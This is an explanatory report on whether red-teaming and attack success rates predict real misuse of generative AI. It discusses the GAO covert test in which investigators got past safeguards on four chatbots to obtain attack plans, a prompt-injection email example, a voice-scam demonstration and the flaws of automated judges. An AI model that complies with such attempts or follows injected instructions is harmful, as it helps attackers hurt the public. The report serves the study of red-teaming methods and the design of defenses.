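# How well red-teaming results predict misuse of generative AI models

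## Red-teaming, misuse risk and what connects them

A generative AI model produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. Red-teaming one means trying to make it behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. The attackers, or "red team", ask it for things the developer has forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon or a nude picture of a real person, and record which attempts succeed. Developers usually do this before releasing the model. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that companies present red-teaming as proof that they act responsibly, and that regulators rely on it to keep AI from harming the public.

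Misuse risk is the harm we should expect people to do deliberately with a model, given how many try, how many succeed and how bad the results are. A red-team result describes what a model did under test. Whether it helps forecast misuse depends on how the model's behavior under test relates to what people will do with it.

### From war games to chatbots

Red-teaming comes from the military. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, date the term to the 1960s, when the US military used a "red team" to model the Soviet Union. The practice later spread to computer security. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency used red teams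 to test its own classified systems in the 1980s, and organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work in the 1990s. These attackers had a definite target, usually a network they were not supposed to enter, and it was fairly clear afterwards whether they had got in.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed red-teaming AI, and Microsoft founded an AI red team the same year. At first the team looked mainly for conventional security holes and for inputs that fool a classifier. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people began using the term "red-teaming" more loosely, for any attempt by testers to coax unwanted output from a model.

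Feffer and colleagues reviewed six such exercises and found three types of team. The first is made up of chosen experts, such as the more than 50 OpenAI consulted before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The second is a crowd. Anthropic had several hundred untrained crowdworkers try to make a chatbot misbehave and published the resulting 38,961 attacks, and at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023 more than 2,000 volunteers attacked the largest language models. In the third type, language models attack and a program, called the judge, decides whether each reply counts as harmful. Microsoft's team had more products than people could test by hand, so it built an automated tool, PyRIT, to help its testers keep up. By October 2024 the team had tested over 100 products, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025).

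The makeup of a red team affects what it finds. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, crowdworkers short of time kept testing whatever was easiest to break and left harder areas untouched. Experts tested more deeply in the subjects the company had picked them for. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". That definition doesn't specify who tests, for what or for how long, so we learn rather little from hearing that a company has red-teamed its model.

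A threat model, which is a description of who might attack, what they want, what resources they have and how they would proceed, supplies much of what is missing. In an example from Bullwinkel and colleagues, a scammer sends an email containing a hidden instruction to someone who uses an assistant to summarise their emails. The assistant fails to distinguish it from legitimate instructions and includes a malicious link in the summary. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) instead consider a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spends over two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. A test designed around the scammer would reveal almost nothing about what the novice could do.

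Much red-teaming tests safeguards, which are the measures a developer uses to stop misuse, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and banning accounts. Most of these depend on the developer running the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a malicious user can retrain such a model to remove its safety features and share the altered copy, while the developer can neither recall it nor see what people do with it. They add that retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and skill, which for now limits this danger mostly to well-resourced actors. Still, when red-teaming finds that an open-weight model refuses harmful requests, users can later remove those refusals.

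### The chain from output to harm

One can write the harm that a model adds as a product with a subtraction at the end:

**added harm = (people who try × share who get a usable output × share who carry the act through × damage per act) − harm that would have happened without the model**

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same factors but counts attackers and attempts per attacker separately. Its baseline is what attackers achieve with little or no AI.

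The subtraction rests on two related ideas. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the other tools they already have. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what existing tools already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) builds a framework around marginal risk and finds that past studies of seven kinds of misuse mostly did not assess it clearly. Uplift can affect more than one factor in the product. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes between a higher chance that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to target richer or better defended victims.

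Suppose a text model can write the letters for some kind of fraud. Every figure in this table is invented.

| Invented figures for one year | No model | Model as released | Better safeguards | Better safeguards, more users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who try | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Share who get usable letters | 10% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of those who carry the fraud through | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
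| Completed frauds | 20 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Damage at $20,000 each | $0.4m | $2.0m | $1.0m | $3.0m |
| Harm added by the model | – | $1.6m | $0.6m | $2.6m |

A red team measures something like the second row. It might report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a judge counted as producing the forbidden output. That rate would fall by half in both right-hand columns, but the added harm falls to $0.6 million in one and rises to $2.6 million in the other because the model has more users there.

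The calculation is crude in at least two ways. It assumes that people give up when the model refuses them, but some would return to whatever they used before, so the real gain from better safeguards would be smaller. It also assumes that the 5% stays constant, but better safeguards mostly turn away less determined people, and those who get past them are probably more likely than average to finish what they started.

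Clymer and colleagues deal with part of this by putting time into the calculation. Let *a* be the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage from a success, and *p(t)* the chance that an attempt succeeds after a person has spent time *t* on it. Then

**added risk = a × D × (average of p(t) with the safeguarded model − average of p(t) with no model)**

where the averages run over how long would-be attackers are willing to persist. The red team measures how much time it takes to get round the safeguards for a given number of harmful requests. Say, with invented numbers again, that a novice using an unguarded model reaches a 4% chance of success after ten weeks, and that evading the safeguards costs six weeks more. The 4% then arrives in week sixteen, and anyone who would have quit in week twelve never gets there.

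This is about the most direct method anyone has proposed for estimating harm from a red-team measurement, but it still needs expert guesses for *a*, *D* and people's persistence. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also assume that the number of attempts each year is fixed, which may be adequate for novices trying to make a pathogen but would be a poor assumption for any misuse that people take up because it has become easy.

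### An intimate image and a biological weapon

Non-consensual intimate images, here those made with AI, are sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Suppose a student gives a model a photograph of a classmate and asks for a nude version. If the model complies, most of the harm is done, because a sexual picture of the classmate now exists without their consent. Sending it round the school makes things much worse but takes a few seconds and no skill, so the share of people who "carry the act through" is close to one. The same holds for AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to make or possess in most countries.

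For these harms, the output a red team elicits is very close to the injury itself. Red-teaming does not measure how many people will ask for such output, or how many of them could have used another tool instead. Those numbers are hard to find by other means too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such imagery as a well-documented misuse of AI, but says systematic data on its prevalence and severity remain limited.

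A chatbot's harmful answer about a biological weapon comes early in the pathway to an attack. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* marks the point on each pathway to harm where planning gives way to physical work, and a chatbot's answer in a test falls on the planning side. In a hypothetical plot with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. If a model raises the chance of success at one step to 90%, the overall chance rises to just under 6%. If it raises the chance at every step to 70%, the overall chance rises to about 17%. Modest help at every step can therefore matter more than excellent help at one, and a red team that grades answers one at a time cannot measure this combined effect.

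The number of steps also affects who is most likely to carry out an attack. The paper *Who Should We Fear More* models biological risk as a chain of this kind, and assumes that weak actors vastly outnumber powerful ones but are less likely to complete each step. It finds that the likeliest attacker is a powerful actor when there are many steps, but that weaker actors can quickly become the likelier source as the number falls. An AI model that removed a step altogether would therefore increase the number of people who pose a serious risk, as well as the chances of success for those who already do.

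The biological case is still just as serious, because a single success could do enormous damage and even a small chance of one is a large risk. But its test results are harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies were acting on uncertainty about the later steps, which nobody had observed.

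So red-teaming measures only one link, the share of people who get a usable output, and only under test conditions. Testers' judgements of how bad an output is may help estimate the damage. The number of people who try, the share who follow through and the baseline have to come from other sources. These are human uplift studies, which compare how well people do malicious tasks with and without AI; records of abuse; and adversary capability mapping, a step-by-step analysis of who could use a model to do things they couldn't do before.

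Even the observed link between red-teaming results and misuse can change after a model is released. Clymer and colleagues note that far more people then search for ways around the safeguards, and that anyone who finds one may share it with people who could never have found it themselves. More generally, CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none.

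Murray and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI companies' safety frameworks, which set thresholds for what a model can do without measuring the resulting risk. The complaint is fair, but their alternative, a full risk model, relies on experts' estimates for many of its numbers because, as they concede, data on harm traceable to AI are scarce. Red-team results cover less of the chain leading to harm, but they are measured rather than estimated.

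### Can it, will it, and will people use it so?

Discussions of red-teaming can easily confuse whether a model can do something harmful, whether it will do it when asked, and whether people will use it that way. The terminology itself confuses the first two questions. CSET found that people use "red-teaming" interchangeably with "capability elicitation", which means testing what a system is able to do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats them as separate steps, with a red team looking for flaws in the safeguards around a model once it has passed a threshold of dangerous capability.

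The difference matters because a model that often complies with harmful requests can be less dangerous than one that rarely does. A small model may comply with every request about weapons but have only rudimentary knowledge to offer, so it would do terribly in a test of refusals and yet be of little use to anyone. A much more capable model might refuse 999 such requests in 1,000 and give real help on the last. CSET sensibly suggests running the same exercise on a version of the model without its guardrails. If that version's answers are useless too, the safeguards were not what prevented the harm.

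Neither test settles what people will do with a model. For persuasion, there is evidence from both experiments and actual misuse. In experiments collected by Bengio and colleagues, AI-written material shifts opinions about as well as human writing does. One of them, with 8,221 participants, measured a shift of 21 percentage points for AI-written propaganda and 23 for real covert propaganda. But when AI companies investigated influence operations that used their models, they found little sign that the public had widely shared the output. Getting propaganda in front of readers often costs more than writing it, and a model that writes well does little to reduce that cost.

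Assessments of AI's use in cyberattacks have changed over time. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk through automated detection of software vulnerabilities, because older tools and defences already existed. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers were using AI in their operations. They could not tell whether AI had made attacks more numerous or more severe, because nobody knew how many there would have been without it.

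## What red-team exercises and covert tests have found

Most red-team exercises also lack a baseline. Testers record what they got out of a model but seldom check what they could have done without it. This gap is easiest to see in a covert test that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative agency of Congress, ran in the spring of 2026 and designed carefully in almost every other respect.

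### Four chatbots and two planned attacks

In *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), GAO tested whether someone could use ordinary commercial chatbots to plan an attack. Its staff chose two scenarios with the help of experts: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned the four most used platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to the scenarios, two to each. The published results identify the platforms only by the letters A to D, so readers cannot tell which company's product did what.

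In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the full report, the consultant Brinsa (2026) explains that the investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They had decided to end each test once the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours if it had not. All four platforms produced such information in under 12 working hours. Safeguards triggered on every platform, for example by refusing requests or removing information, but the investigators got past them every time.

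GAO had begun with prompts prepared in advance from government, nonprofit and academic sources. Brinsa reports that these failed on all four platforms, so GAO would have reported that all four products were safe if it had stopped there.

GAO then checked the plans by consulting a bomb squad commander and a specialist at an association of electric companies, visiting suggested locations, and looking into whether buying the materials would trigger reporting requirements. Investigators built nothing, and GAO acknowledges that it could not verify every step. They also found mistakes, including misplaced roads on a map, as Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. An attacker who visited the locations would probably notice such mistakes, as GAO's staff did, but one who trusted the chatbot might not.

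Headlines about the test included FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Brinsa notes that GAO used "viable" to mean that someone could probably act on plans based on what the platform had supplied. This is an expert judgement about a plan and does not establish whether the attack would work.

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the test, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release. The improvements may well be real, but outsiders can't check them against the test results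 because GAO did not link those results to specific platforms.

OpenAI's reply was the most informative. The company reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three, just under 1%, fell short of its current policy. GAO still judged that ChatGPT, like the others, had supplied enough to plan an attack. A model can therefore meet its company's policy in more than 99% of its responses and still, in GAO's judgment, give a user enough for an attack plan. Those three responses may have contained most of the important information, or it may have been spread over many answers that each looked acceptable, which is roughly Brinsa's interpretation. OpenAI and GAO may also have different standards for what is acceptable. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

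### The comparison GAO did not make

In *Artificial Intelligence*, its online summary of the report, GAO says that the information "wasn't new", but that the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. GAO measured the hours, but the method described in the report included nobody who planned the same attacks without AI, so the weeks or months are an estimate.

GAO could have made the missing comparison with fairly little extra work. It could have given a second team the same scenarios and a search engine, then asked its outside experts to rate both sets of plans without telling them which was which. GAO would have measured a large saving in time if the second team had needed three weeks, but the added risk would look much smaller if that team had needed 15 hours, even though everything in the report would still be true. Uplift trials with human participants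 include a comparison group for this reason.

GAO's estimate is plausible because chatbots are good at collecting and organizing scattered material. But planning may not be what usually stops would-be attackers. Some may give up while trying to get materials, lose their nerve, or talk to an informant. Faster planning would do little about these obstacles, although it could draw in people who would never have spent weeks on research.

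Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO investigation, told reporters that "the AI public safety threat is no longer theoretical" and promised hearings for January 2027. She also said that without action by Congress, it was a matter of when someone would use AI in a major attack. GAO found that a patient person can get this kind of help, which supports her first claim. To assess her prediction, we would need to know how many people are trying and how much the help improves their chances, and GAO studied neither.

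The investigators' choice of persona also limits what the result shows. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit watchdog, and the broadcaster CNN posed as 13-year-old boys to test ten chatbots. Leading chatbots helped them plot violent attacks, according to GMA Network's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. A chatbot might refuse to help an impulsive teenager but help a patient adult, or the reverse, so a test with one persona can't replace a test with the other.

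### Eighteen hundred prompts about hacking

GAO's test gives no failure rate, but Scale AI, which sells red-teaming to AI developers, businesses and governments, published some rates for cyberattacks in November 2026. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes 1,849 prompts written by people. The prompts cover eight kinds of attacker capability, from scouting a network to stealing data, and use 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Scale tested six models with them in September. A language model judged each reply and marked it as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on.

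The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts (about 810). Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the two best stayed below 1%.

Scale has a commercial interest in these numbers. Its article advertises the service, and it may have been grading its own customers, since frontier developers are among its clients. But a government test found a gap in the same direction. According to the trade publication GovConExec, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek responded to 94% of malicious prompts designed to get round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The US government is not neutral about Chinese competition either. Still, two testers with different interests both found wide gaps between models, so Scale's finding is unlikely to be just marketing.

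These rates are better suited to comparing models than to forecasting what people will do with them. Scale's staff wrote the prompts to test the models, whereas Oathout and colleagues say that most people who ask an AI model for security help are defenders. The 44% therefore applies to Scale's prompts, and the share among real requests could be far lower. A reply counted as a violation also may not be useful, because the judge assessed whether it was specific enough to act on, which is a weaker test than running the code against a defended network.

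Each prompt in Scale's test was a single message with a single reply, which makes models easy to compare but only measures what happens when someone asks once and gives up. On every platform GAO tested, its prepared prompts failed but persistent attempts succeeded. A model could therefore score under 1% on Scale's test and still help a persistent attacker almost every time.

Oathout and colleagues recommend a more demanding test than the one behind their headline figures. They advise clients to test a model the way attackers use it, as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, and to have cyber experts judge the result. They also advise grading whole conversations, because attackers split a job into parts that each look harmless.

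The grading scheme has two steps. Graders first rate the request without seeing the reply, because a dangerous reply can make the request look more malicious than it was, and a harmless one can make it look more innocent. They then rate how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. A user who gets an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while one who gets working code only needs a target. A working scanner counts as a medium-level finding if the user wanted to check their own code and as a critical one if the user named a victim.

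This is an improvement on counting forbidden words or topics. Scale calls the second rating "capability uplift", which is a confusing name. The rating measures how close the user is to a finished attack after the reply, not how much the reply adds to what other tools would have provided, so a reply can score high while giving no uplift in the usual sense.

Oathout and colleagues argue against refusing too much because a legitimate developer turned away by a closed model loses help, while an attacker will switch to a more permissive model. This is probably right for many attackers. But it also means that a low violation rate at one company predicts less misuse of that company's model and is a rather weak predictor of the total number of attacks.

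### Why Microsoft separates red-teaming from benchmarking

A benchmark gives every model the same questions so that the scores can be compared. By that definition, Scale's 1,849 prompts are closer to a benchmark than to a red-team exercise, even though red-teamers wrote them. In their account of Microsoft's work, Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that benchmarks measure harms that somebody has already defined, while a red team can look for harms that a new ability has made possible.

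Microsoft's red team tested a language model for its powers of persuasion. The team got the model to accept the aim of scamming someone, then connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software so that it could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. Testing the model against a list of forbidden questions would not have revealed this danger, because it came from combining the model with other tools that anyone could get. The demonstration showed that a scammer could build such a system, but it did not measure how many people would fall for it or whether it would earn more than a team of human callers.

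The lessons include much advice on making findings relevant to real misuse. The team starts with a plausible harm and works backwards to how an adversary might cause it. It prefers simple attacks because real attackers mostly use them. It also tests complete products where it can, because an attack that works on a bare model may fail against a product with filters, and a test of the model alone will miss weaknesses in the software connected to it. The setting also affects how much a failure matters, because one customer may use a model to write stories while another uses the same model to summarise patients' records.

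This makes each finding more informative about misuse but harder to combine with others. Each of the team's more than 80 operations had its own target and imagined attacker, so we can't add up the findings into a failure rate. If a later product has fewer findings, it might be safer, or its red team might have been less inventive. Microsoft's approach gives up the comparable numbers that benchmarks provide about familiar harms in order to find unfamiliar ones. A developer needs both methods, and should be wary of reading the results of either as a forecast of misuse.

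### Six early exercises and how they differed

Red-teaming exercises have varied widely since the first generation of chatbots. The six that Feffer and colleagues reviewed differed so much that "red-teamed" meant something different in nearly every case.

| Target | Red team | Rounds of testing | Harmful examples published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (DeepMind) | Language models | One | Some |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers | One | All 38,961 attacks |
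| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | Experts | One | None |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Experts | Several | Some |
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | Experts | Several | None |
| Various models (DEF CON) | Volunteers | One | None |

Testing in several rounds let a team use early results to choose where to look next. The Claude 2 exercise focused on national security risks, while the goal of most others was to find "harmful" behavior in general. Developers often chose a broad goal hoping that testers would try many things, but Feffer and colleagues found that this did not always happen.

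Testers had different kinds of access to the models, which affects what their results mean. Crowds and most experts used an ordinary programming interface, but some experts got versions without safeguards. An expert's success against a model without safeguards shows what the model can do, while a volunteer's success at DEF CON shows that a member of the public with little time could get past the safeguards. A press release can report both as "red-teaming found vulnerabilities" without distinguishing between them.

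Automated red-teaming could try a great many prompts and still miss some kinds of harm. Developers often trained the programs that judged offensiveness on existing collections of bad replies, so the programs recognised only certain kinds.

There is no standard for reporting, and half of the six exercises published no examples of what they found because the organisers said the details were too sensitive. Withholding details is reasonable when they would help someone build a weapon, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the failures were serious. Publicly funded results can also be withheld. In October 2024, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems at a two-day event run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute never published the results, reportedly because of political pressure (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept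 a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*).

Feffer and colleagues conclude that red-teaming is useful to developers but that presenting it as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater". Their sample was small and depended on what companies chose to disclose, so it is weak evidence about work done in private. They propose a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, including whether testers' resources realistically match those of the adversary. That question may be the most useful one for predicting misuse, because a failure that took a team of specialists a month to find has quite different implications from one that a volunteer found in ten minutes.

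### Who does the testing

Organisations can also miss failures that a red team could have found. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 15 people in China who red-team generative models. Six worked inside technology companies, five in universities, and the rest for independent testing firms or on government projects. Their average age was 26, more than half had under a year's experience, and only two were women.

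The interviews suggest that red teams missed risks partly because they seldom built their tests around the people who would use a product. Subtler harms to vulnerable users therefore tended to go unnoticed until after release. Some red-teamers also held marginal positions at work. Ren and colleagues blame these problems on organisational resistance, inertia and what they call "mediocracy". They want companies to draw on user research and to red-team throughout development.

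Research on corporate ethics teams suggests that pressure to launch a product can crowd out ethical concerns, and that employees who raise them may take a personal risk. A company may then treat red-teaming as a procedure to complete, focusing on compliance rather than on finding problems.

Fifteen interviews in one country are too narrow a sample to show how often this happens. Participants were recruited partly through other participants, which tends to produce people with similar experiences. The study also didn't compare what red teams reported with what later went wrong. But the mechanism is believable, and it casts more doubt on reports of no failures than on reports of serious ones, because an inexperienced tester in a company impatient to launch may easily overlook a failure but is much less likely to invent one.

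### How far one success goes

A success in a red-team exercise proves that a failure is possible for someone who puts in as much effort as the testers did. What else can be inferred depends on the exercise's design. GAO beat the safeguards on all four platforms it tested, and ABC News reports that it ran its experiment once on each. If each platform had a 50% chance of withstanding a team like GAO's, the investigators would have beaten all four only one time in 16, so it's a fair guess that the safeguards, taken together, were weaker than that. The result is much weaker evidence about any single platform, because one that withstood nine in ten such attempts could still have failed the one time GAO tested it.

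The amount of effort matters because attackers differ in patience. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case was willing to spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. A delay of less than 12 hours is trivial to such a person, though it might stop someone whose anger lasts only an evening. GAO's investigators probably had an advantage over the novices they impersonated, because they had studied published tests before starting and were paid to continue after each refusal. GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

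These results don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use. A test with four successes contains no information about how many of the chatbots' millions of users ask for an attack plan or persist when refused. More red-teaming would not provide that information, though a company could look for it in its own records.

A success is more useful to an attacker when less work remains afterwards. In Reuters's tests of whether Grok would make sexualised pictures of real people, a success left almost nothing more to do, but someone with the bomb plans from GAO's test would still have had to carry them out.

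Red-team findings also go out of date, partly because developers can use them to fix the failures they describe. All four companies say they have changed their systems since GAO's test. If those changes worked well, the test helped prevent misuse but is now a poor guide to how much remains. The results may still be a fairly good guide if the changes covered only the particular prompts that succeeded. GAO would have to repeat the test to find out.

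## Whether attack success rates measure safety

Repeating a test is informative only if the new result can be compared with the old one, and the usual basis for comparison is the attack success rate. Developers cite it to show that a safeguard works, and researchers use it to rank models. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported an attack success rate. But *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that comparisons of these rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them.

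### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues, all at Microsoft, find that red-teaming studies commonly compare attack success rates that don't measure the same thing. They illustrate the mistake with a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors care about these figures as estimates of how future patients will fare. If the researchers had counted survival after two years for the new treatment and after three for the old, the comparison would be invalid, however many patients took part.

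What an attack success rate estimates depends on three choices, which together form a "probabilistic threat model". The success criteria define which responses count as harmful. The goal distribution describes what attackers want from the system and how often they want each thing. The conditions cover the rest, such as the attackers' resources and what they know about the system. Given all three, there is a true probability of success:

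**α = probability that a response meets the success criteria, for a goal drawn from the goal distribution, under the stated conditions**

Testers can't observe α, so they use a list of prompts in place of the goal distribution and a judge in place of the success criteria. They then report the share of prompts on which the judge recorded a success. This attack success rate is normally the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeeded, because testers may make many attempts at each goal.

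Two attack success rates are comparable if they meet two requirements. Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities. Measurement validity means that each reported rate accurately measures its underlying probability. A bigger sample guarantees neither, since it only reduces random variation. A precise definition of a harmful response doesn't guarantee them either. In the paper's example, testers could define a harmful response as one containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly without learning anything about safety.

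### Prompts that nobody needed to refuse

An attack success rate can overstate how unsafe a model is if some of the prompts are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts from an earlier comparison of attacks, where each prompt was meant to break AI companies' usage policies. When the prompts were sent unaltered, models gave supposedly harmful responses to between 31% and 52% of them, and to 80% or more in some categories. But one prompt asked how adult content creators manage their online presence, and answering it would not break the policies on any reasonable reading. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues thought that complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. They considered seven borderline and two harmless.

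Comparisons between types of harm are also unreliable when the prompts differ in severity. If a model fails on more fraud prompts than weapons prompts, the fraud prompts may have been milder. The comparison would be sound if both sets reflected what users ask for, but estimating failures across real requests is also hard.

### One attempt or fifty

Suppose a system gives a harmful response to a forbidden request 2% of the time, and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

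**1 − (1 − 0.02)^k**

If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). For the same system, a tester who tries each goal once would report 2%, while a tester who tries each goal 50 times and counts any success would report 64%. Both figures are correct, but the first applies to a person who gives up after one refusal and the second to a person who will ask up to 50 times.

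The calculation also assumes that every goal has the same 2% chance. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), a mathematical analysis of repeated attempts, shows that the gain from trying again depends on how the chances are spread across goals. If half the goals have a 4% chance and the other half have none, the average is still 2%, but 50 attempts succeed on only about 44% of goals. If attempts always succeed on 2% of goals and never on the rest, 50 attempts work no better than one. Testers can't calculate the effect of persistence from an average, so they have to measure it.

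Published comparisons have mixed success rates for a single attempt with success rates over many attempts. In one case that Chouldechova and colleagues analyze, researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack and 31% for a rival, but their attack had 392 responses per goal and the rival had one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. The researchers' attack may still have been better, but those two rates can't establish it.

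The same researchers had concluded that certain decoding settings, which control how much chance enters a model's choice of words, make models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with the same 100 prompts on chat versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. They collected 49 responses to each prompt at each of 49 settings, or 240,100 responses per model. On the larger chat model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random.

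More randomness lowered the chance of success for many prompts but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average success rate. But more prompts succeeded at least once over 49 attempts, because even a small chance per attempt will often produce a success in that many tries. So most of the apparent vulnerability came from combining random settings with counting a prompt as successful if any attempt worked. The smaller chat model did show a clearer rise in its single-response rate, so the original claim was not entirely wrong.

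Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much more often sophisticated attacks succeed than simply repeating a prompt. They sent each of the 160 prompts unaltered 50 times and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best attack in the earlier comparison had scored 88% on the same model, also with about 50 attempts. The two results relied on different judges, so five points is not a reliable estimate of the gap, but anyone who claims that an attack works should first show that it succeeds more often than repeating the unaltered prompt.

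Changing the number of attempts can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on a small open-weight model. In the original setup, the first attack had a success rate of 64% and the second 32%. After they changed the number and organisation of attempts so that each attack could produce at most five responses per goal, the rates were 16% and 66%. The exact figures deserve little weight because they ran each version once, on 50 requests, and changed more than one thing. They suggest plotting success against the number of attempts, which is a good idea because readers could then choose the point that matches the attacker they are worried about.

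### When the judge is wrong

Suppose now that two tests use the same goals and the same number of attempts. The judge may still make different mistakes on different systems. If it catches a share *c* of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share *w* of harmless ones, the rate it reports will on average be

**reported rate = c × α + w × (1 − α)**

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two hypothetical systems that each actually fail half the time. The judge classifies about 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the reported attack success rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. The table applies the same error rates to two other hypothetical systems, A and B, that are not equally safe.

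| Invented test of 1,000 responses | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful responses | 300 | 200 |
| Harmful responses the judge catches | 228 (76%) | 180 (90%) |
| Harmless responses the judge wrongly flags | 112 (16%) | 240 (30%) |
| True rate | 30% | 20% |
| Reported rate | 34% | 42% |

System B is safer, but the test ranks it as more dangerous. A tester who knew the error rates could undo the damage by rearranging the formula:

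**α = (reported rate − w) ÷ (c − w)**

This gives 0.18 ÷ 0.60, or 30%, for A and 0.12 ÷ 0.60, or 20%, for B. But someone has to check a sample of each system's responses by hand to find *c* and *w*. Chouldechova and colleagues report that studies rarely do this.

Real rankings have flipped in much the same way. In one study they cite, a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT put it at 64% and 36%. Either at least one judge was badly wrong about at least one model, or the two used very different definitions of success.

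Wan and colleagues tested how the choice of judge affects attack success rates by giving eight automated judges identical responses from two versions of Llama. One of the researchers labelled the responses by hand and found nearly equal success rates of 4.2% and 5.0%. The rates were 4.4% and 1.9% with the HarmBench classifier, and 3.5% and 7.7% with OpenAI's moderation tool. The HarmBench classifier missed many responses to requests for misinformation, while the moderation tool flagged a number of refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs or weapons. The other six judges found almost no difference between the models, so a reader's conclusion could depend on which judge a paper used.

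It is less clear how inaccurate judges are in general. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels. The best one, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each, agreed with people on 92% of one set of responses and 95% of another. The HarmBench classifier agreed with them on 88% of the first set. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which draws on 6,642 human labels, reports much lower accuracy for the same classifier. When requests were unaltered, it was right about only 45% of one model's responses and 58% of another's, where guessing would get 50%.

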